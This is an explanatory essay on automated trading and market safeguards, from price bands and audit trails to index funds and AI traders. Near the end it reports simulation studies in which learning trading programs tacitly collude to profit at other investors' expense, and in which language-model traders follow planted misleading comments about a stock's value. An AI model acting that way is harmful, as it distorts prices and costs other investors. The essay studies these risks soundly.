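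In section 4's model, *g* is 1.2 with three selling programs, so an initial fall of 1 percent grows to 7.4 percent after four rounds and triggers the 15-minute halt. If enough buyers arrive during the halt to lower *g* to 0.5, the fall ends at about 9.5 percent. If none arrive, the programs resume selling as before. A pause can also frighten people, as the weekend before the 1987 crash may have done.

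### Price bands for single shares

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of trading pauses for individual stocks, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Price bands replaced these pauses in stages between April 2013 and May 2014. A band bars trades outside a range around a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The central processors that publish the national best bid and offer also calculate the bands.

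The band for a large company's share is usually 5 percent either way, so a share with a reference price of $50 can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. When the best offer falls to $47.50 and every buyer is bidding less, trading continues only if, within 15 seconds, someone buys all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it everywhere for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

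The bands block sudden moves but let gradual ones through. The reference price changes whenever the five-minute average has moved at least 1 percent away from it. A share that falls steadily by 1 percent a minute is only about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the band. It could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) compared the bands with the trial pauses. Pauses became rarer in the largest companies' shares and more common in the rest. Cancelled trades, which they used as a rough measure of obvious errors, did not fall overall. The designers had meant the 15-second wait to deal with momentary shortages of orders and the five-minute pause with real changes in value. But prices tended to return to the old band after a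 pause, which suggests that momentary shortages were causing pauses too.

The bands also created a new condition, in which the best bid or offer lies outside the band and nobody may trade at it. Moise and Flaherty counted over two million cases in smaller companies' shares in less than four months. Nearly all ended within five minutes, but more than 4,000 lasted over half an hour.

### Checks on orders and systems

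Price bands do little to stop a firm that sends far too many orders at ordinary prices, as Knight Capital did. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that look like mistakes.

Each of Knight's orders was small and valid, so only a running total could have caught the problem. The SEC's market access rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and the SEC's case against the firm was largely that it checked orders before they reached the router and so missed the orders the router itself produced. Checks also take time, so firms that compete on speed have a reason to keep them as short as the rule allows.

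In 2014, after several breakdowns at exchanges, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which requires exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading venues to test their systems, maintain backups and report serious faults promptly. The regulation doesn't cover trading firms such as Knight. It also treats each system separately, so testing the NYSE's new retail programme would not have revealed Knight's old code.

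### August 24, 2015

On August 24, 2015, safeguards on different parts of the market interfered with one another. Share prices had fallen abroad, and by 9:30 a.m. that Monday SPY was more than 5 percent below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The E-mini had fallen by 5 percent, the most that the Chicago exchange's rules allowed before 9:30, so its price could not reflect how much lower traders expected prices to go.

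Sell orders far outnumbered buy orders on the NYSE, where people still ran part of the opening by hand. The fund manager BlackRock (2015) says almost half of the stocks listed there had not opened by 9:40. Exchange-traded funds that held those stocks were already trading.

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. Suppose a fund was worth $100 on Friday, split equally by value between two companies' shares. On Monday, one share opens 5 percent lower and the other has not opened. If the second also opens 5 percent lower, the fund is worth $95, but if it opens 25 percent lower, the fund is worth only $85. An arbitrage firm doesn't know which will happen, and it can't sell the second share to protect itself. It might offer $80 for the fund or stay out of the market, so investors who have placed orders to sell at any price may get much less than the fund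 is worth.

The price bands then stopped trading in many of the funds. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the SEC counted 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while about 80 percent of such products had none. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, looked only at funds and found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569.

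BlackRock attributes 773 of the halts to rising prices and 505 to falling ones, so the bands more often interrupted a recovery. A fund worth $95 that had fallen to $70 would reach the top of a 10 percent band at $77. If it reopened after each pause at the price where it had stopped, it would stop again at $84.70 and $93.17. Getting back to $95 would take three pauses, which would last at least 15 minutes in total. Anyone who needed the fund's price to value another fund or an option would also have to wait.

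The bands could also be set around the wrong price at the open. If a share opened without a trade, its first reference price was halfway between the best bid and the best offer. With a bid of $40 and an offer of $90, the reference price would be $65, and a 10 percent band would prevent a share worth $50 from trading at that price. The exchanges changed this rule in 2016 and later that year proposed changes to how shares reopen after a pause.

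The NYSE's late openings can't explain all of that morning's price swings. According to InvestmentNews, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung sharply, although the stocks it held had opened on time.

### March 2020

A market-wide halt avoids the problem of August 2015 because the funds stop trading along with the shares they hold. Such halts occurred on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the coronavirus spread, each time after a 7 percent fall. On the first three days, prices recovered slightly after the pause and then fell further, according to the law firm Sidley (2020). On the 18th they rose slightly, but the S&P 500 still closed more than 5 percent down.

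The halts were meant to make trading more orderly, so the fall in prices doesn't mean they failed. The pandemic was genuine bad news, and a rule that held prices up would have kept them too high. Researchers have looked for signs that the halts did make trading more orderly.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used detailed trading records to estimate how trading would have gone without the halts. The halts made prices move more sharply and widened spreads immediately after trading resumed, but they also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. It also found that exchanges reopened shares at noticeably different times, so for a while related shares were again trading in some places and not in others.

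Some economists fear a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, judged the halts a success in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release for its own study. Global Trading reports that the study found traders holding back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Investment Executive reports that returns settled and selling pressure eased after the halts, though the study also found wider spreads.

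The trade group represents the businesses that operate the halts, but the two studies agree on the main points, including the cost to anyone who had to trade just after reopening. Both studies rely on the same crisis, in which four halts occurred within ten days. No fall has reached the 13 percent limit, so nobody knows how traders behave when a second halt is near.

### Reconstructing what happened

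During a trading pause, people can find out what is happening only if they can see the orders. The SEC and the CFTC published their joint findings on the Flash Crash on September 30, 2010, 147 days after a fall that had lasted 13 minutes. In a statement as SEC chairman, Gensler (2023) recalled that regulators had no combined record of orders readily available.

Regulators had also automated their own work piece by piece. For decades the SEC sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, and in the late 1980s it replaced them with electronic requests that people still call "blue sheets". According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a 1996 settlement required Nasdaq's regulator to build a record of orders, and a settlement in 2000 required options exchanges to build another. The records were in different formats, and combining them was slow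 and prone to error.

Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record, the consolidated audit trail. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. In July 2024, 14 years after the crash, the exchanges told the SEC that the system was complete.

The audit trail covers shares and listed options, and records when a broker receives an order and every time anyone routes, changes, cancels or executes it. If a broker splits an order for 1,000 shares among three exchanges, the broker and the exchanges each report their part. A computer links the reports by their identifying numbers and reconstructs the order's history. Investigators can follow one customer's trading across several brokers, which no earlier system let them do easily. The SEC has used the data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of customers, according to CNA's *Wall Street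 regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

The 2016 plan projected 14.6 trillion records a year. In 2024 the system received 154 trillion, more than ten times as many. Options quotes on a typical day grew from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025. The SEC had estimated running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Their 2026 budget was about $156 million after a series of cuts. The speed race contributes to these costs because every quote a firm posts and cancels within a fraction of a second adds to the record.

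Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, also complains in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the exchanges make decisions without enough regard for others.

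Other critics objected to the government holding a database of investors' names and trades, and a lawsuit challenges the SEC's authority to require the system. The SEC met much of the privacy objection in January 2026, when it permanently ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years. Investigators still see a code for each customer, but they have to ask brokers for the name. This slows insider-trading cases but has less effect on reconstructing a crash, which mostly requires the order records.

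Some of the savings could do more harm to investigations of crashes. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old, but the American government brought its case against Navinder Sarao nearly five years after the Flash Crash.

On November 20, 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same information as before. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which are likely to pass them on, so investors may still pay. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication. It is milder than the abolition urged by Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, contributed.

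Even when complete, the audit trail leaves out futures. It would have shown how the fall spread among shares on May 6, 2010, but not the mutual fund's order for E-mini futures.

### Auctions and deliberate delays

Halts and audit trails do not change the ordinary method of trading. Budish and colleagues recommend replacing it with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

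Suppose these orders arrive during one interval. Buyers want 300 shares at up to $50.11, 400 at up to $50.10 and 300 at up to $50.08. Sellers offer 200 shares at $50.07 or more, 300 at $50.09 or more and 400 at $50.10 or more. The exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.07 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
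| $50.08 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| $50.09 | 700 | 500 | 500 |
| $50.10 | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| $50.11 | 300 | 900 | 300 |

More shares can trade at $50.10 than at any other price, so all 700 trade at $50.10, including those whose buyers would have paid $50.11. Sellers who asked for less than $50.10 sell all their shares. Those who asked for exactly $50.10 sell the remaining 200 between them, regardless of whose order arrived first.

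Suppose a market maker has offered 100 shares at $50.02 when news raises their value to $50.10. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest rival buys them at $50.02 and makes 8 cents a share. In an auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, rivals bid against each other for the shares, and the highest bidder gets them. This competition pushes the price close to $50.10, so the market maker loses almost nothing.

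If auctions were held every tenth of a second, being a ten-thousandth of a second faster would help only when news came in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which is one time in a thousand. Firms would have much less reason to pay for faster connections, and market makers could charge investors a narrower spread.

If only one exchange adopted auctions, it would have trouble attracting traders because prices would keep moving elsewhere between auctions. Anyone buying shares on one exchange to sell on another would also have to wait to learn whether the first trade had gone through. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had held auctions every few seconds for years, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Auctions also would not end feedback loops. The E-mini's fall on May 6, 2010 lasted long enough for about 7,800 auctions, and a program that sold in proportion to recent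 trading volume could have sold in every one.

Deliberate delays are a smaller change. IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that time, IEX's computer receives price changes from other exchanges and updates orders that investors have tied to the national best price. This prevents fast traders from reaching those orders while their prices are out of date. The delay doesn't protect a market maker's ordinary quote, because the market maker's cancellation travels through the same coil.

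Regulation NMS protects only quotes that are available immediately, so the SEC had to decide whether a delayed quote qualified. In 2016 it ruled that a delay this short did not disqualify a quote. Another exchange later proposed delaying orders that take a quote but not messages that cancel one, which would have protected market makers directly. The SEC rejected the proposal in 2020, after objections that it favoured one group of traders over another.

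### Keeping people for the difficult moments

Beunza and Millo use the term "blended automation" for the NYSE's combination of a matching engine and occasional auctions run by people. They compare the people on the floor to pilots, who take over from the autopilot for takeoff, landing and turbulence.

In 2010 the switch from the matching engine to people was automatic. When a share's price moved past a set threshold, the computer stopped matching orders and the designated market maker could hold an auction. This normally happened about 50 times a day, but it happened more than 70,000 times on the day of the Flash Crash.

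Beunza and Millo use the trades that exchanges cancelled after the crash to compare the designs.

| Exchange | Trading floor for these trades | Cancelled trades |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE | Yes | 0 |
| Nasdaq | No | 12,306 |
| NYSE Arca | No | 4,903 |
| Direct Edge | No | 1,816 |
| BATS | No | 1,094 |

The three rival companies together cancelled over 15,000 trades. Arca belonged to the NYSE's owner but traded electronically, so good management at the parent company can't explain the difference. A halt in trading at the NYSE can't explain it either, because the exchange's market share was 26 percent between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon, up from 21 percent on previous days.

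Beunza and Millo think people's judgment limited the fall in Procter & Gamble's share price at the NYSE. When the price began to drop, brokers ran to the post where the share traded and discussed the fall with the market maker. They knew of no news that could explain it. A trader who was there said market makers had to remember that "what's happening everywhere else is not real". The share fell as low as $39 on other exchanges but only to $56 at the NYSE.

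The automatic slow-down explains most of the NYSE's zero better than the trading floor does. Spread evenly over the trading day, 70,000 switches would still have come at three a second, far too many for people to consider one by one. Arca had neither the floor nor the slow-down, so comparing it with the NYSE can't show which one mattered. Chicago's five-second pause also worked without a trading floor.

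The comparison has other weaknesses. Most of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which the NYSE floor did not trade. When the NYSE slowed trading in a share, other exchanges could ignore its price, and orders sent to them may have found few buyers. The NYSE may therefore have protected its own prices partly by making prices on rival exchanges worse. The market-share figures and the claim of zero cancellations come from a letter by the NYSE's own lawyer, although official figures confirm the claim about cancellations.

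The count of cancelled trades also covers only the most extreme prices. Procter & Gamble had been trading at around $60, so its fall to $39 was too small for the exchanges to cancel those trades. The difference between $39 and $56 is better evidence for the floor than the count of zero cancelled trades, but it comes from one company's stock, and much of the explanation for it comes from people whose jobs depended on the floor.

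The events of August 24, 2015 showed the disadvantage of relying on people to open trading. The SEC had suspected that even IBM's late opening in 1962 affected the whole market. By 2015, computers needed the prices of NYSE shares to value hundreds of funds that were already trading. Carefully running the auction in one share could leave all of those funds without a reliable price.

Blended automation may also be hard to sustain. Beunza and Millo doubt that a few short auctions a day are enough to train new brokers and market makers, and firms that earn more from their programs may stop investing in people. Beunza and Millo also warned that halts for single shares might take away the NYSE's power to switch to manual trading. By the time they published in 2015, price bands covered every listed share, and the same rule governed when trading stopped on exchanges with and without a floor.

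## Automating the decision about what to buy

People at the mutual fund group that sold futures during the Flash Crash had decided to sell, and their program set only the timing and size of the orders. In most of the automation described so far, people likewise judged what a company was worth, and computers delivered, matched, published and settled the resulting trades. Portfolio insurance was a partial exception because a formula determined how much to sell, but nobody used it to compare one company with another.

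A trading system can work well whoever makes the decisions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading systems, describes a 1993 experiment by the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder. Their computer traders bid at random, under a single rule against trading at a loss, and still achieved nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as people did. But Gode and Sunder had given each trader a value for the goods. Investors in a share market have to estimate value themselves, and their estimates lead the market to favour one company over another.

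### Index funds

An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's total market value. If the list has three companies worth $1 trillion together, a fund with $1 billion to invest buys 0.1% of each.

| Company | Market value | Fund buys | Portion of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 billion | $600 million | 0.1% |
| B | $300 billion | $300 million | 0.1% |
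| C | $100 billion | $100 million | 0.1% |

The fund's managers need to know only the companies' market values. Suppose a false rumour doubles A's share price. A now makes up $1,200 billion of a $1,600 billion market, or 75 percent. The fund doesn't sell, because its holding of A has also doubled in value and still matches A's share of the market. It now puts 75 cents of each new dollar into A, up from 60. Other investors have to notice that the rumour is false.

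People choose these funds because they charge lower fees. According to The Economist, a typical exchange-traded fund charged about 0.1 percent a year in 2019, compared with perhaps 1 percent for a fund whose managers pick shares. On $10,000, that is $10 a year instead of $100. Most share-pickers have failed to earn back the difference over long periods.

In September 2019, funds that track an index held more in American shares than actively run funds for the first time, with $4.3 trillion. By the end of 2024, index funds held about half of all the money in American long-term funds, according to the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade group. These figures leave out pension funds and other investors that copy an index themselves. The economists Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon used the burst of trading that occurs when an index changes its members to estimate the holdings of all index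 investors. They found that these investors held about a third of the American stock market in 2021, roughly twice the share held by index funds alone.

Shares also carry votes. Fund managers who picked shares could respond to a badly run company by voting against its directors or selling. An index fund can't sell while the company remains in the index, so voting is its main remaining influence. The Economist worried that a few very large fund managers would end up with disproportionate power over companies, even though the investors who chose a cheaper fund had not been asked who should supervise the directors.

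### Who pays for the research

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that prices can't reflect everything investors could know about companies, because investors would then earn nothing by finding it out. Suppose research costs a firm $1 million a year. With five firms doing it, prices are often wrong, and each firm makes $3 million by trading on what it finds. This attracts more firms, whose trades correct prices and leave smaller errors to profit from. The number stops growing at, say, 20, when what each firm makes from trading only just covers the cost of its research. If prices became perfectly accurate, all 20 would lose $1 million a year and stop doing research, and prices would then no longer reflect any.

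Whether index funds make prices less accurate depends on which investors switch to them. If clients leave the research firms and five of the 20 close, prices become less accurate and the other 15 earn more, which gives new firms a reason to start. If the people who switch had been trading on hunches, a source of error in prices disappears, but the research firms also have fewer people to profit from, so fewer firms can cover their costs. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, these two effects on accuracy cancel exactly, as long as some investors still find research worth buying and others don't.

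The economists Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche used the holdings of American institutions to estimate how much of this self-correction happens in practice. They found that when some investors stop responding to prices, the others respond more strongly, but make up only about two-thirds of the loss. They estimate that 20 years of growth in passive investing made demand for individual shares about 11 percent less responsive to price. That is a modest change for such a large shift of money. It describes how investors trade, not how well prices predict companies' earnings, which is covered later.

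### How far a flow of money moves prices

An employee whose monthly pension contribution goes into an index fund buys shares without learning anything about the companies. In textbook theory, her purchase should hardly affect prices, because better-informed investors will sell to her as soon as shares become slightly too expensive. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen disputed this in a 2021 working paper, estimating that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5.

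They attribute this to the fixed rules many large funds have about how much to hold in shares. Suppose funds that must keep 80 percent of their money in shares own the whole stock market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds. A saver gives them another $1, and the funds try to spend 80 cents of it on shares. Nobody outside the funds has shares to sell, so the price rises until the rule is satisfied again. The funds now have $21 outside the stock market, which has to be 20 percent of the total, so their shares must be worth $84. Trying to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has raised the market's value by $4, five times as much.

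Real markets contain investors without such rules, so Gabaix and Koijen had to measure the effect. They compared movements in the market with purchases by large groups of investors that went beyond what all groups were doing at the time. This works only if those purchases had nothing to do with news. If an insurer bought because it expected higher profits, the price may have risen because of the profits rather than the purchase. Other economists, including Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp, object that investors respond differently to a price change they expect to last than to one they expect to reverse, and that the usual methods of estimating demand confuse the two. Companies can also issue new shares when prices are high, which should reduce the effect over time.

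The $5 figure is therefore much less certain than the general finding that purchases can move prices even without news. It also applies only to money entering or leaving the stock market as a whole. A saver who moves $1 from a share-picking fund to an index fund changes which shares her money buys, but not the total amount invested in shares.

### Similar models and August 2007

Quantitative funds judge companies by formula. A fund using a simple formula might rank 3,000 companies by share price relative to earnings, buy the cheapest tenth, and sell the most expensive tenth short. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the whole market falls, the gain on the shares sold short roughly offsets the loss on the shares the fund owns.

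Two funds can end up with nearly the same holdings without communicating. Their analysts read the same academic journals, buy the same data on prices and accounts, and test their ideas on the same few decades of history, so the same formulas look good to both. Each fund may still believe it has spread its risks across hundreds of companies.

Borrowing makes the overlap dangerous. Take a fund with $100 million of its own capital that holds $400 million of shares and has sold another $400 million short. If the shares it holds fall 1 percent and the shares it has sold short rise 1 percent, it loses $8 million, or 8 percent of its capital. To return to $8 of positions for each dollar of capital, it has to shrink its positions from $800 million to $736 million. It sells shares that have fallen and buys back shares that have risen, which pushes prices further against every fund with the same positions.

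The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo think this happened in the second week of August 2007, when several successful quantitative funds suffered extraordinary losses at once. The overall market rose on August 7 and 8 while the funds were losing money. Khandani and Lo couldn't see what the funds held, so they calculated the returns from a very simple strategy of buying the previous days' worst-performing shares and short-selling the best. It would have lost nearly 7 percent over the three days to August 9 and regained almost 6 percent on August 10. Investing with borrowed money would have multiplied both the loss and the gain.

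Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold in a hurry in August 2007, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage securities, and that this set off sales by funds with similar holdings. The quick recovery supports their explanation, because prices that fall on bad news about companies don't usually return within days. The average daily return of the strategy they simulated, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007 as more money pursued the same opportunities, which helps explain why funds had borrowed so much to keep their profits up. Their account is an inference from the simulated strategy's behaviour, and nobody has publicly confirmed who sold first.

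### Company reports written for programs

Programs that choose shares increasingly read text as well as numbers. American companies file their annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, which kept logs of who downloaded them. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang used these logs in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (circulated in 2020, published in 2023). They counted a computer as a machine reader if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. Downloads by machine readers rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

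Companies whose reports were read more often by programs made them easier to process, for example by separating tables clearly from text. These companies also changed their wording. Many programs judged a report's tone by counting negative words. The standard list of such words, compiled at Harvard for general use, included "tax" and "liability", though both are routine in a company's accounts. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance, and investors adopted it in their programs.

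After that, companies with many machine readers used fewer of the words on the new list than companies with few. They did not cut back similarly on words that only the Harvard list counted as negative. Better news alone should have made both kinds of word rarer. Cao and colleagues can't observe what a company's lawyers were thinking, and companies that attract many programs may differ in other ways. But the timing and the difference between the two lists are hard to explain unless companies were writing partly for the programs.

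Loughran and McDonald had built their list from reports written for people to read, and its use changed how companies wrote later reports. A fund that tests a tone-reading program only on old reports won't detect this change. A company can take advantage of the program without lying by describing a loss in words that aren't on the list.

### Do language models trade alike?

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. They can read a report without a preset list of words to look for and reply with an order to buy or sell. If many investors use the same few models, their trades may become more alike, and researchers have begun to test this in artificial markets.

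Some of the results are reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested four language models in a laboratory experiment that others had run on 32 finance professionals. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or waits. Traders herd when they ignore their own clue and follow the crowd. The models traded on their own clue 61 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the set-up, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models made less sensible decisions when Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, so they had learned some human associations as well as how to reason.

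But traders can act alike without copying each other. Hansen and Lee's traders received separate clues, whereas two funds that give their models the same company report start from the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading situations each. They removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. The remaining behaviour was more alike among models that scored higher on general ability tests. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so using several suppliers may do less than expected to stop models from acting alike.

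Write σ² for the variance of one model's leftover behaviour, ρ for the average correlation between models, and *N* for the number of models. The variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but does not change the second. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. Averaging ten independent models would reduce the variance to 0.0021, but with this correlation it falls only to about 0.011. The estimate comes from seven models, each of which appears in six of the 21 pairs compared, so the pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

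Ross and colleagues then built a market for one stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Prices followed the value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In a second version, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Orders from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

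The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the second version partly tests whether models follow bad instructions. The good result in the first version has a weakness too, because the researchers gave the models an estimate of the share's value instead of having them produce one. Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for that estimate, and we can't learn that from a market full of traders who agree on how to use it.

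The wording of news can also change which models trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with 15 traders, five from each of three families of small models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The Mistral traders acted on 14 percent of their opportunities when an announcement of layoffs was purely factual, and on 75 percent when it included some explanation. With the explanation, they placed 57 percent of all orders, though they were only a third of the traders. Across 30 matched markets, the total went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

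In a second preregistered study, Li and Bandyopadhyay took six new announcements and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts. On average, this shifted about a fifth of trading decisions from one family to another, and about a seventh when they repeated the test with different wording. The families that gained were consistent in only three of the six cases. The study didn't measure whether prices became less accurate, and larger models might be steadier. But companies write their own announcements, and Cao and colleagues' results suggest companies will learn which words a new generation of programs responds to.

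Language models may also remove some of the hesitation that often keeps people from acting on what they say they expect. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models' trades followed their stated expectations more closely than people's usually do, which would let a shared mistake reach prices sooner. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that no experiment has yet tested whether language models' herding increases under stress.

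### Traders that learn not to compete

Another kind of program starts with no knowledge of markets and learns by trial and error. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) placed two such programs in a simulated market and found that they learned to make more money than they would have by competing, though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

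Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and that each share bought raises the price by a cent. This table applies the formulas in Dou and colleagues' model to those invented figures.

| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price rises by | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
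| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| First breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each could earn still more by trading more while the other holds back, so one would expect them to compete. When they both hold back, the price corrects only half of the $12 error, instead of the two-thirds it corrects when they compete. Their extra profit comes from whoever sells to them at the wrong price.

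The programs in the simulation use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table of scores, one for every order size it could choose in every situation it can recognise. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. With the settings that Dou and colleagues chose, that makes 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, or 46,500 scores. After each trade the program updates one of them:

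new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

At first it picks orders at random. As time passes, it more and more often picks the order with the highest score.

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. The programs ended up holding back in two ways. The first arose when few random trades disturbed the price and many other investors traded without regard to news, so a program could infer from the last price whether the other had held back. Both continued to hold back after a small price movement, but after a large one they traded heavily for a while, which worked as a punishment for not holding back. Economists had described this strategy in human cartels decades earlier.

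Where random trades dominated, prices revealed too little for this to work, and the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program places a large order just as random traders happen to buy too. The price shoots up, the program loses heavily, and its score for large orders drops. The program then avoids large orders, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. A lucky large order raises the score, but the program then keeps placing large orders until the score falls to a realistic level. Only bad luck has a lasting effect, so both programs become too cautious, which benefits them both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the more the programs profited from holding back, the less accurate prices became and the harder it was for others to trade without moving them.

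In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the finance writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. This matters in law because competition authorities generally look for communication or shared intent. When economists noticed in 1994 that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding odd eighths, investigators could ask the dealers what they had said to each other. With two programs that use tables of scores, there is no conversation to ask about. But other investors lose the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

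A more serious limitation is how far the simulation is from a real market. The main experiments have only two traders, and Dou and colleagues found that adding more reduces the extra profits. The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their behaviour to stabilise. At one round a second during trading hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years, though firms can train programs in simulated markets before using them. The type of program also matters. In an experiment described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Q-learning programs tended strongly to withdraw early, while language models handled the same conditions well. Dou and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and do not estimate how common such behaviour is on any exchange.

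### What firms use now

Surveys show that financial firms use artificial intelligence widely but rarely let it operate fully autonomously. In November 2024 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of nearly 120 financial firms. It found that 75 percent already used artificial intelligence, and another 10 percent said they planned to start within three years. More than half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. These figures include uses such as fraud detection and customer service, so the proportion of investment decisions that programs make alone could be higher or lower.

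The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that artificial intelligence had appeared in over half of patent applications for automated trading each year since 2020, up from 19 percent in 2017. Patents show what firms are working on, but many never lead to a product. The IMF also found that the few exchange-traded funds that use artificial intelligence to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed share funds took more than a year.

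The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that firms might come to depend on the same few suppliers of models and therefore trade in similar ways. It had little data on how many firms used each model. Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiments suggest that even good data would be incomplete, because the models firms have installed may not be the ones that trade on a given day.

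Some programs already trade real money without human approval, mostly in cryptocurrency. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed 3,505 accounts whose owners let language models trade for them over 21 days in February and March 2026, and a smaller group that summer. About 43 percent of positions were at least 3 percent ahead at some point in their first day, but almost half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues appear to run the systems they studied, which makes the poor results more believable. Results from small, volatile crypto markets are a weak guide to how a pension fund's program would trade shares.

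Ordinary share-picking still seems to need people. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from four widely used systems and found misunderstandings of finance, outdated facts and invented facts. With careful guidance and supervision, the systems could beat the market. They forecast better when they worked from companies' official filings, which companies have been adapting for machine readers.

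Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term. Programs would gather information, propose trades and carry out some of them within set limits, while people inside existing firms would approve important trades. Gong supports this view with argument rather than measurement, but it fits the surveys and the incentives of firms, which remain responsible for what their programs do.

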